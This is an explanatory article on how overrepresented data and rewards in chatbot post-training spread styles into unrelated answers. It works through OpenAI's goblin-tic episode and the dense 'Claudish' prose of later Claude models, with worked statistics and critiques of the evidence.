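# How overrepresented conversation styles in training data spread into a chatbot's unrelated answers

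## How is a chatbot tuned, and what is its default style?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. This further training, called post-training or tuning, makes the chatbot useful and sets its default style, including how long its answers are, whether they use bullet points, how warmly they open, and which phrases recur. The tuning data covers many kinds of conversation in unequal amounts, and developers reward some kinds of answer more heavily than others. When one kind of conversation or answer gets far more than its share of the data or reward, its style can appear in answers to unrelated requests.

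The easiest way to see how this could happen is to follow one ordinary request through the stages of training. Suppose someone asks, "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?"

### From text prediction to an answer

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Given the laundry question, a base model may produce an answer, three more laundry questions, or the rest of a forum thread, since all of these follow such a sentence somewhere on the web. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that base models tend to be unstable when they answer questions directly, so the researchers placed three sample answers before each question. The samples' formatting carried over into the models' answers, so the researchers ran two versions, one with the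 samples' lists and bold type and one without. A base model's style therefore comes from its training text and from the text just before the question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the range. The developer collects requests with example answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. As before, for a request x and an example answer y, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given everything before it. Every token has equal weight in this sum, whether it belongs to the friendly opening or the advice about cold water. *WildTrace* (2026) lists format and style among the things SFT aims to teach.

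Most companies do not publish who writes the example answers, but the Allen Institute for AI released the whole recipe for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,152,112 prompts for the SFT of the chat version. About 14 percent of them, 302,406, come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. The team replaced replies written by older OpenAI models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with replies from GPT-4.1. If a laundry question came from WildChat, a member of the public would have written the question and an OpenAI model would have written the example answer.

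A model can't learn from imitation alone which of two decent answers is better. It can learn this from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with the preferred one marked. In the classic arrangement, people choose the preferred answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) fits the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so if raters like bullet points, using them raises an answer's score.

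Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 was tuned with DPO, and models determined which answers were preferred. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one came from a model in the same family about a fiftieth of that size. In others, a GPT model judged the answers.

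The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, known as rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check arithmetic or code but not advice on stain removal, so for open-ended chat Ettinger and colleagues had a language model judge each answer and score it between 0 and 1. Their algorithm compares several rollouts for the same prompt. If all of them give the same sound advice, training reinforces those that the judge scores higher for other reasons, such as tone or layout. Many developers add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving its answer probabilities away from those of a reference model. Olmo 3's RL stage had none, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

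Newer recipes keep the order of the training stages but change where the training signal comes from. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation as the standard paradigm. In on-policy distillation, a model writes responses and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used more than ten specialist teachers for this, so each teacher's phrasing can pass into the final chatbot. Its developers also dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to check, the same network that writes the answers grades them against rubrics (written lists of criteria), using only a small set of human annotations. Some rubrics cover style directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds expressiveness and creativity among the criteria for chat and role-play in GLM-5,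 a Chinese model.

The last influence on a chatbot's style is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message and that takes effect after all the training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes the system prompt for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality, which described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". With that prompt, the laundry answer might open with a joke about tannins. Removing the prompt ends its direct influence but leaves the habits that tuning has put into the model's weights.

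### Default style and verbal tics

A chatbot's default style is how it writes when no one asks for a particular style. Companies sometimes describe the default they want. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described it as warm, empathetic and helpful. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the document's detailed style guidance in October 2026, reasoning that the style of an answer should fit each user's preferences. OpenAI also warned that its models do not yet fully match the document, so anyone who wants to know their actual default style has to measure it.

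Researchers can measure the effect of each training stage when a developer releases checkpoints, the saved copies of a model after each stage. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models questions with one-word answers, then examined which stage led them to agree. In the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, the answer most common across all the models had a share of 0.23. After SFT its share was 0.54, partly because the model had learned to answer questions at all. Preference tuning and RL changed the share little after that.

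Other features settle later, during preference tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that Olmo 3 used bold type roughly six times as often after preference tuning as after SFT, and wrote substantially longer answers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measured how much of a user's informality a model mirrors. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.413 as a base model, 0.039 after SFT and 0.009 after preference tuning. The base model's score is unreliable, because it dropped to 0.023 when the researchers framed the exchange as a transcript. The comparison between SFT and preference tuning is more reliable because the framing stays the same, and mirroring fell at that stage in all ten model lines. Someone who asks about the shirt in slang and lower case will probably get an answer in standard English.

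Tuning can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays by the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten topics. Em dashes fell from 0.49 per thousand words in the base version to none in the tuned one, and formatting marks fell from 28 to 5. The em-dash result is weak evidence because it rests on four dashes, but the drop in formatting contradicts the common assumption that tuning always adds more.

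Some parts of a default style are useful and some are tics. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or discourse pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The paper reviews existing studies and public complaints, and collects no new model answers. It covers pet words such as "delve", stock openings, formulaic contrasts, routine praise, canned empathy and needless headings. A frequent expression is not always a tic, because technical terms need repeating and reassurance can suit a personal disclosure. "That sounds really difficult" may be right after a bereavement, but it is a tic if a chatbot keeps saying it about problems as minor as a wine stain.

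### How one kind of conversation gets more than its share

The most obvious skew is in how many examples each type of content gets. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an SFT mixture of about 5.27 million examples, 51 percent of them mathematics and code with answers from other companies' models. That skew is deliberate, but others are not. When the Olmo team assembled chat prompts for RL, a few role-play characters dominated the WildChat material. One, named Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 samples. The team limited each character to ten instances and capped WildChat at 35 percent of the prompts for preference tuning.

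The data mix affects how a model chats. In trials on the previous Olmo generation, the team added one kind of data at a time to a base mixture and ran AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares chat answers with those of a reference model. Adding WildChat raised the score from 5.8 to 19.2, and no other addition raised it above 6.8. AlpacaEval measures the judge's preference, so it reflects style only indirectly. The number of examples of each kind is only a rough guide to their influence, because SFT usually sums errors over tokens, which gives long answers more weight than short ones.

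A style can also be over-rewarded when the examples look balanced. In Olmo 3's unfiltered preference data, the winning answers tended to be longer, and in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs they were at least 538 tokens longer than the losing ones. Ettinger and colleagues write that models learn this bias along with the intended lesson about quality, and for chat they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. They saw a related effect in RL. When they rewarded the model only for following exact instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as instruction scores rose, whereas a mixture of rewards kept both high. The reward for OpenAI's Nerdy personality was biased towards metaphors with goblins in them.

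Finally, a developer may save the model's own rollouts and use them later as training examples. For selected prompts in the Turing mixture, for instance, the model's current checkpoint generated ten candidate replies. Ordinary RL discards a rollout after using it to update the model, but a saved rollout can enter the next model's SFT data. The next model can then learn by imitation a habit that the earlier model learned from rewards. Sorting the data by topic would not reveal the habit, because the prompts may be about anything.

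The case against these skews makes three separate claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others:

- A skew changes the default style. Testing this properly takes two tunings that differ only in the skew.
- The style spreads to unrelated tasks. Here the test has to use tasks in which the developer neither showed nor rewarded the style. If judges favoured bullet points everywhere, then bullet points everywhere are no sign of spread.
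- Developers cannot easily isolate the style afterwards. "Isolate" has two senses, tracing a style to its cause and confining or removing it without changing anything else, and a developer may manage the tracing and still fail at the removal.

### Counting a tic

All three claims need a way to count. Wu and colleagues propose two measures, each for a given pattern, model, language and subject area:

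I = responses that contain the pattern ÷ all responses

U = responses in which at least one occurrence of the pattern is unwarranted ÷ all responses

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 household questions and ends 300 of the answers with an offer of further help. Readers judge the offer unnecessary in 210 of them. Then I, the share of answers with the offer, is 30 percent, and U, the share with an unnecessary offer, is 21 percent. A text search is enough to measure I, but people have to read each case in context to measure U, and Wu and colleagues ask researchers to report how much those readers agree.

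Both measures depend on length, since a longer answer has more places for a pattern to occur. If a phrase occurs once per thousand words on average, at random and independently of its earlier uses, the share of n-word answers that contain it at least once is 1 − e^(−n/1000).

| Words per answer | Occurrences per 1,000 words | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 200 | 1 | 18% |
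| 500 | 1 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |

If preference tuning lengthens the typical answer from 200 words to 500, the average number of times a phrase appears per answer more than doubles even if its rate per word stays the same. Preference tuning often does lengthen answers, so a before-and-after comparison that ignores length will wrongly suggest that verbal tics have spread. The rate per thousand words can mislead in the opposite direction. A closing offer that appears exactly once in every answer falls from 5 per thousand words to 2 over the same change, though users still see it every time. Researchers need both the count per answer and the rate per thousand words, along with the length of the answers.

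Judging whether a chatbot overuses or underuses a pattern also requires knowing how often people use it. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin version of the "not X but Y" contrast. Human reference texts had 0.942 per 10,000 characters. The models that companies serve over the internet overused it, with between 2.38 and 8.68, roughly two and a half to nine times as many. Ten of twelve smaller open checkpoints underused it, with fewer than 0.5.

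The human texts have to match in purpose too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the difference between the base and tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo varied clearly with genre, so an average over all genres would hide much of it. A poor match can also greatly exaggerate differences from human writing. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text and found headers amplified by 16,853 percent on average. Some of that increase is real, since one tuned Olmo model put headers in nearly every output. But headers were rare in the human text, and when the baseline is close to zero, almost any use of them produces a huge percentage. For the wine stain, the fair comparison is with answers of about the same length that people write to a stranger's household question.

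## How did one personality setting put goblins into ordinary ChatGPT answers?

In late 2025 ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other small creatures into answers that had nothing to do with folklore. In April 2026 OpenAI published an account that traced the habit to a reward meant for the optional Nerdy personality. The company gave that reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, so the goblins in other answers may have spread from the Nerdy training.

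### From a minor quirk to "legal goblins"

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started counting specific verbal tics. A safety researcher there had come across a few goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the count. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it now thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

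The creatures became hard to miss with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Hacker News user pants2 reported in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that the word came up in over half of conversations, and three times within four messages in one of them. One of the three was "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected other lines, including an explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins". Both are tics in the sense defined earlier, because goblins are irrelevant to both law and ovens.

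### Two thirds of the mentions from a fortieth of the answers

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, each with its own instructions. In ChatGPT's live traffic, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses and 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". OpenAI did not publish the number of mentions, but these shares are enough to compare how often the word appeared in Nerdy responses and in the rest. The table assumes 300 mentions in 100,000 responses, chosen only to give round numbers.

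| Setting | Responses | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| All others | 97,500 | 100 | 1.03 |

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did, whatever the true total. But a third of the mentions appeared in responses under other settings. Some of these must have been legitimate, since people ask ChatGPT about fairy tales and fantasy games, and OpenAI's word counts do not separate legitimate mentions from unwarranted ones.

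OpenAI took the concentration as evidence that the model hadn't simply picked up an internet fashion, because a fashion should have spread more evenly across settings. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, because the model could have learned the word from the internet and the reward could have made it use the word more often. That seems right, since RL can only reinforce something that the model already writes now and then, and "gremlin" was air force slang for unexplained aircraft faults long before it was a joke about software.

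The ratio of 78 also reflects several causes. The Nerdy prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which encourages odd metaphors even without any special reward. People who choose a nerdy mentor may also ask different questions from other users. Comparing two versions of the model helps separate these causes from the effect of training. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces a chart from the company's post showing how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. The table adds OpenAI's figures for Friendly and Default.

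| Personality | Change in mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Professional, Efficient | little change or a slight fall | about 1 |

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between Nerdy and the other settings in GPT-5.2. If the published shares describe GPT-5.4, and the rate of goblin mentions across all the other settings grew as much as it did in Default, then Nerdy responses from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as the rest. If the rate across the other settings tripled instead, the figure is closer to six times. Either way, the gap was far smaller before GPT-5.4, so a playful prompt and an unusual set of users can explain only a small part of the GPT-5.4 gap, unless OpenAI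 rewrote the prompt or the users changed a great deal between the two models. More likely, training had changed how the model responded to the prompt.

### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, so a difference in topic could not explain a difference in score. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

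The company does not give the number of datasets. If 76.2 percent is a simple share of them, the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour goblins in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1.3 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this because the researchers singled out this reward after looking at others, but it is much stronger if the audit covered hundreds of datasets.

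The size of the advantage isn't public either. It didn't have to be large because, as andreea points out, a tic with a small advantage appears in more rollouts and so gets more chances to be rewarded. If each round of training raised the rate by 5 percent, about 75 rounds would be enough for the fortyfold growth seen in Nerdy responses. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but nobody reading a few answers from one round to the next would have noticed a change that small.

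The skew was therefore in the scoring of answers, and counting conversations by type would have given little warning of it. Nerdy made up a small share of ChatGPT's traffic. Its share of the training prompts may have been quite different, but OpenAI has not published that figure.

Christoph Riedl, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that a company may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, while the model optimises for it in a very narrow way that the company never intended. It is unclear exactly what scored the answers. Riedl thinks human feedback was likely involved, and Mother Jones describes human evaluators ranking the responses. OpenAI's account mentions only a "reward signal". That could equally have been another language model grading answers for playfulness, in which case the preference for goblins may have originated in that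 model.

### With and without the Nerdy prompt

The audit could explain why goblins appeared in Nerdy answers, but not why they appeared in other answers. To find out whether the style was transferring, OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by "nearly the same relative proportion" without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to other answers.

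That phrase describes relative growth, and two rates can grow in proportion while staying far apart. It does not mean that ordinary answers came to mention goblins as often as Nerdy ones. If training doubled both of the illustrative rates in the first table, Nerdy answers would go from 80 mentions per thousand responses to 160, and all other answers from about 1 to about 2. A person who never used the setting would then see a goblin in about one answer in 500, up from one in 1,000.

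The comparison is still good evidence that the habit spread beyond its prompt. But both sets of samples came from a model trained with the Nerdy reward, so the comparison varies only the prompt, not the reward. Another reward that slightly favored whimsy in every setting would also have raised both rates together, without any transfer. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out, but it doesn't rule out weaker contributions from elsewhere.

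The figures from live use also seem to conflict with those from training samples. If relative growth had been the same everywhere, Default would have risen about fortyfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as Nerdy did, but it rose by 64 percent. The training comparison follows samples probably drawn from tasks that OpenAI selected, while the live comparison covers finished models answering whatever the public asked. Later training may have reduced the habit in ordinary answers. Professional and Efficient hardly changed, perhaps because their instructions left little room for metaphor. OpenAI does not reconcile the two results. Until someone does, the live figures are the better guide to what users saw, and they show a real but modest spread into ordinary answers.

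Mentions of the creatures also grew much more under Quirky, Cynical and Friendly, which all ask for a distinctive tone of voice, than under Default. The model may have associated the creatures with having a strong character in general, so that any request for character brought some of them out. A comment under the LessWrong post *Goblin mode 24 hours later* fits this explanation. The commenter had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and praised an early goblin, after which goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn of the thread. The praise alone could have caused that, so the anecdote is weak evidence.

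### GPT-5.5 and the repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. Most of that drop can be explained without any change in the model. In the first table's example, moving every Nerdy user to the other settings would cut the total from 300 mentions to about 103. The drop confirms that the Nerdy setting had been the main source of the mentions, but it doesn't show that the model itself had become less likely to mention goblins.

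The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered a Nerdy setting, yet its goblin mentions rose above those of GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints a picture that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, got when he asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters, and it looks much more like a goblin.

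A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI's explanation is that the rewarded answers had gone back into training as examples to imitate. That is plausible, but GPT-5.5 may also have had the Nerdy reward in its RL, even though it launched without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not say whether it did, so the goblins could have come from the old examples, the reward, or both.

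Riedl thinks the delay comes from how companies train models. He told Northeastern Global News that they commit a whole data centre to a run for months and have little influence over it once it has begun, so an unwanted habit may surface only months later. In this case, the company was already training the next model when it understood the previous one's habit.

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. Because GPT-5.5 was already trained, OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions that Codex places before every request. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April, the day before OpenAI explained the behavior: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are unambiguously relevant to the request. According to Mother Jones, Wired broke the story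 the same day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by joking that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins".

The instruction is much broader than the habit. It covers every animal, including frogs, and relies on the model to judge what is relevant. It also doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who would like to "let the creatures run free", which implies that the habit is still in the model.

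### What the account leaves out

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how common the goblins were. Every published figure is a share or a percentage change, and a rise of 3,881 percent can start from almost nothing. Outsiders' findings are hard to reconcile. pants2 saw goblins in over half of conversations, but *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, written shortly before OpenAI's explanation, reported little sign of them in simple chats. It tested five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, on a few one-off prompts, running each prompt ten times. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. When asked for a creature beginning with G, with no system prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. Under the Codex system prompt, which tells the model not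 to mention goblins, GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times in ten. The author took the results as evidence against reward training as the cause, and leaned towards the explanation that the models have a weak habit that coding personas sometimes bring out.

Ten attempts are too few to settle the question. A model that mentions goblins in a quarter of its answers would still produce none in ten about 6 percent of the time. The prompts were also unlikely to elicit goblins, which appeared as metaphors in explanations, because a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. The two reports also conflict less than they seem to. If one answer in ten contains a goblin, a conversation of seven answers has a 52 percent chance of containing at least one, and ten separate answers have a 35 percent chance of containing none. The rate could be well below one in ten for most people, since the people who post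 complaints about goblins are those who have seen many of them.

The larger gap is that OpenAI reports no ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. OpenAI would have had to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, on the same data and tasks, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and then count mentions of creatures in ordinary answers from both. When it did remove the reward, it also filtered the data, so even if the goblins disappeared, it would be unclear which step had worked. Zhao, Wu and colleagues have since trained small open models on a goblin dataset to study how far such a habit spreads (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026), but OpenAI has published no equivalent study of ChatGPT.

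The finding is also harder to weigh because, as andreea points out, OpenAI did not report confidence intervals, a breakdown by type of task, the share of the SFT data that models had written, or any test of the models after the repairs. OpenAI also did not break down the first rise, after GPT-5.1, by personality, so the link to Nerdy is much better supported for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.1, where the company first noticed the problem. For the first of the three claims set out earlier, that a skew changes the default style, the case has a likely cause and a modest effect but no clean test. It is stronger evidence for the second claim, because OpenAI had confined the reward to one setting and the word still became more common outside it.

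Users had originally complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, but the investigation ended up counting mentions of creatures instead of measuring tone. andreea asks whether compliments and the manner of a wise mentor had increased along with the goblins. The Nerdy prompt explicitly asked for a mentor, so a reward for obeying it could well have strengthened that manner too. OpenAI's account has no figures on this.

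Another LessWrong post, *The goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this leak only because it was a single noun, which anyone can search for. A shift in formatting, in how confident the answers sound or in how they frame an ambiguous question would be far harder to spot. This point is sound. Habits that aren't single words can also be counted, as the Mandarin study of "not X but Y" showed, but a researcher has to suspect a pattern before counting it, and "goblin" got onto OpenAI's list only because one employee happened to have seen a few. The post also guesses that rewards leak between settings much more often than the known episodes suggest, but no measurements support that guess.

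## Did training on code, mathematics and text for other AIs make chatbots harder to read?

During 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its sentences had become overly complex and full of jargon, a habit that searching for a single word would not detect. Some called the style "Claudish". In September, an Anthropic engineer blamed training on mathematics, code and explanations written for other AI models. A study published in October measured the dense style in models from four companies. Its researchers had no access to the companies' training, so the explanation rests on the engineer's statement and on inference.

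### The engineer's explanation

On 23 September 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported an account by an engineer who works on tuning Claude of why Opus 4.6 was the last Anthropic model to write really well. The site gives his name only in Chinese characters, but he is probably Jackson Kernion. He said that Anthropic concentrated more on mathematics and code when it tuned the later models. He also said that those models spent much of their training writing technical explanations for other AI models, which he considers the main cause of their odd style.

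A language model can keep far more text in working memory than a person and pick up finer cues, so wording that suits a model can be too dense for a person. Kernion compared the result to the way of speaking that autistic people might develop if they talked only with one another, which would work well within the group but confuse outsiders. He traced the problem to RL, where some rewards favour answers that help a model understand and others favour answers that help a person. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to compensate by rewarding plain, concise explanations.

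IT之家 does not describe the training tasks, but a hypothetical one shows how this could happen. Suppose one model has to explain a software bug to another, and the reward depends on whether the second model fixes it. The first model makes up the label "stale-write path" in its opening line and uses it again two pages later. The second model still has the opening line in its context and fixes the bug. A person would probably have to scroll back, but that would not affect the reward.

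The timing fits what users had already noticed. When Opus 5 came out, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos* that many people were sick of its "endless overly complex sentences" and said the trend began with Opus 4.7. thezvi suspected that Anthropic had trained Opus 5 mainly as a subagent, a model that carries out limited tasks for another model. In June, the technical blog slhck.info (2026) had guessed that RL concentrated on code edits and so taught Claude to patch a few lines at a time, which works for programs but spoils prose. Kernion's statement deserves more weight than these guesses because he works on the training. But the published account has no figures and no comparison between models trained with and without the suspect material.

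### What the October study counted

For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected text from 14 models. Nine were recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and the other five were small Llama and Olmo models at different stages of training. The text consisted of 120 casual conversations on topics such as getting a first dog, 45 sessions of fixing bugs in public code, and 980 persuasive essays on school assignments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in the conversations and coding sessions.

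Software then searched the text for features that earlier reading research had linked to extra effort.

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "leave the job you hate" | Unusual word order, with no word to mark the start of the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "So yes - calendar it" | The word has to be reinterpreted as a verb |
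| Lifeless subject with a verb meant for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out a sentence |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long distance between grammatically linked words | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to hold the first word in memory |
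| Rare word sequences | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Words that are hard to predict take longer to read |

Clark and colleagues inferred reading difficulty from older experiments on each feature and did not test any readers themselves. Their study therefore did not directly test the claim in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) that "readers are paying the price". Many of the phrases they counted are easy to read. "Activities they care about" counts as an object relative clause without "that", and "This process mirrors real-world challenges" counts as a noun used as a verb. A high count shows that a text contains many features that can slow people down. Testing whether they do would require timing people as they read the original and a plainer version, and then checking what they understood.

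To test whether the models could have used plainer wording, the researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly preserves the meaning. If stacked nouns become rarer after the round trip, the model could have said the same thing without them. However, machine translation tends to replace rare wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not translate human texts the same way to see how much they would change. The small Llama models are a partial control, since their text changed little in translation.

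The researchers also compared the models with people, using film subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. These are loose matches, since film characters, for example, rarely explain whether to rent or buy a home. All nine recent models exceeded people on two features, rare word sequences and lifeless subjects, but the only matched human figures for either feature come from the student essays. A professional's essay might contain more of both than a 14-year-old's. However, the researchers left in the students' spelling mistakes, which usually create rare word sequences and so raise the students' figure for that feature.

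### Which models and which kinds of writing

Almost all the recent models used rare word sequences more often than the paraphrases did, in chat, coding and essays. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". But the models used fewer object relative clauses with "that", so the increase reflected a tendency to drop the word rather than a general tendency to use relative clauses. Most of the recent models also used more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the film subtitles did, and had longer distances between linked words, adjusted for sentence length.

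The differences from the paraphrases were smaller in essays. Stacked nouns changed significantly in essays by only two models, and the distance between linked words stayed the same or grew slightly after translation. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges put more pressure on a model to compress, whereas each essay answered a single prompt. In the conversations, the models may also have been copying the style of the Claude model that played the user, while the essays had no simulated user. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because the small Llama and Olmo chat models talked to the same simulated user and their replies changed little in translation.

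The dense features appeared in conversations about guitars and dogs as well as in reports on code. A technical style may have spread to ordinary chat, or the companies may have rewarded dense answers everywhere.

The best clue to the cause comes from the Olmo models, because three versions share a starting point. The features were more common in the ordinary chat model than in the base model, and more common still in the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Olmo Think has only 7 billion parameters, but it differed from its paraphrases as much as the frontier models differed from theirs. So the effect does not require a large model or commercial secrets, and something in the tuning of a reasoning model may be enough to cause it.

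The comparison has flaws, however. The Think version differs from the chat version in its training examples and rewards as well as in its habit of reasoning. Because of a technical problem, it also ran with its own built-in system prompt instead of the one the researchers had written for all the models. The comparison also covers only one family of models.

### What happens when every token costs something

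Clark and colleagues suspect that dense prose comes from a pressure to pack more information into fewer tokens. Human raters tend to favour longer answers, so the researchers connect this pressure with the newer practice of rewarding answers that a program can check. They tested part of the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence, and its reward for a sentence y was

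R = c × f − λ|y|

where c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, |y| is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. "Knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong" are equally correct, but the shorter one earns λ more.

How far this small difference moves the model depends on the KL penalty, which holds it near its original probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty and Δ is the number of tokens saved, the best policy under the reward satisfies

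log(short ÷ long) = log(original short ÷ original long) + λΔ/β

where "short" and "long" are the probabilities of the two versions. Clark and colleagues set β at 0.04 in half of their runs. For a model that starts out choosing each version half the time, and a saving of one token, the formula gives a share for the short version of 56 percent at λ = 0.01, 68 percent at λ = 0.03 and 92 percent at λ = 0.1. With no KL penalty, β is zero and the formula has no solution. The model keeps moving towards the short version for as long as training continues.

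With a KL penalty, the model's preference for short versions grew gradually as λ increased. Without the penalty, the model dropped the optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time at every positive λ, in the two constructions where training had offered the choice. People vary this choice with the context, and they tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

In the three runs with neither penalty, the model's use of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Rewarding only correctness let the style drift but did not push it in any particular direction. If large models behave similarly, training on checkable mathematics and code would not be enough to make prose dense. Something else would have to favour density, such as a penalty for length or a reader that has no trouble with dense text.

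The habit also spread somewhat to other constructions. The model dropped "that" in phrases such as "so that" and "sure that", which were never part of its training. Among four less similar constructions, only one shifted towards the shorter version ("the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house"), and only without the KL penalty. The passive and "in order to" did not shift, and the model already dropped the "of" in "all of the cookies" nearly every time. The trained models also answered 40 open-ended prompts unrelated to the task. This is the most direct test of whether the habit reaches ordinary answers, but the paper only includes plots of the word statistics, with no conclusion about them.

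Even if the habit of dropping "that" had spread everywhere, the result would be far from Claudish, because "knew the answer was wrong" is perfectly clear. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar without anyone asking for it. It does not show whether the same pressure produces stacked nouns and circular conversations.

### Rival explanations

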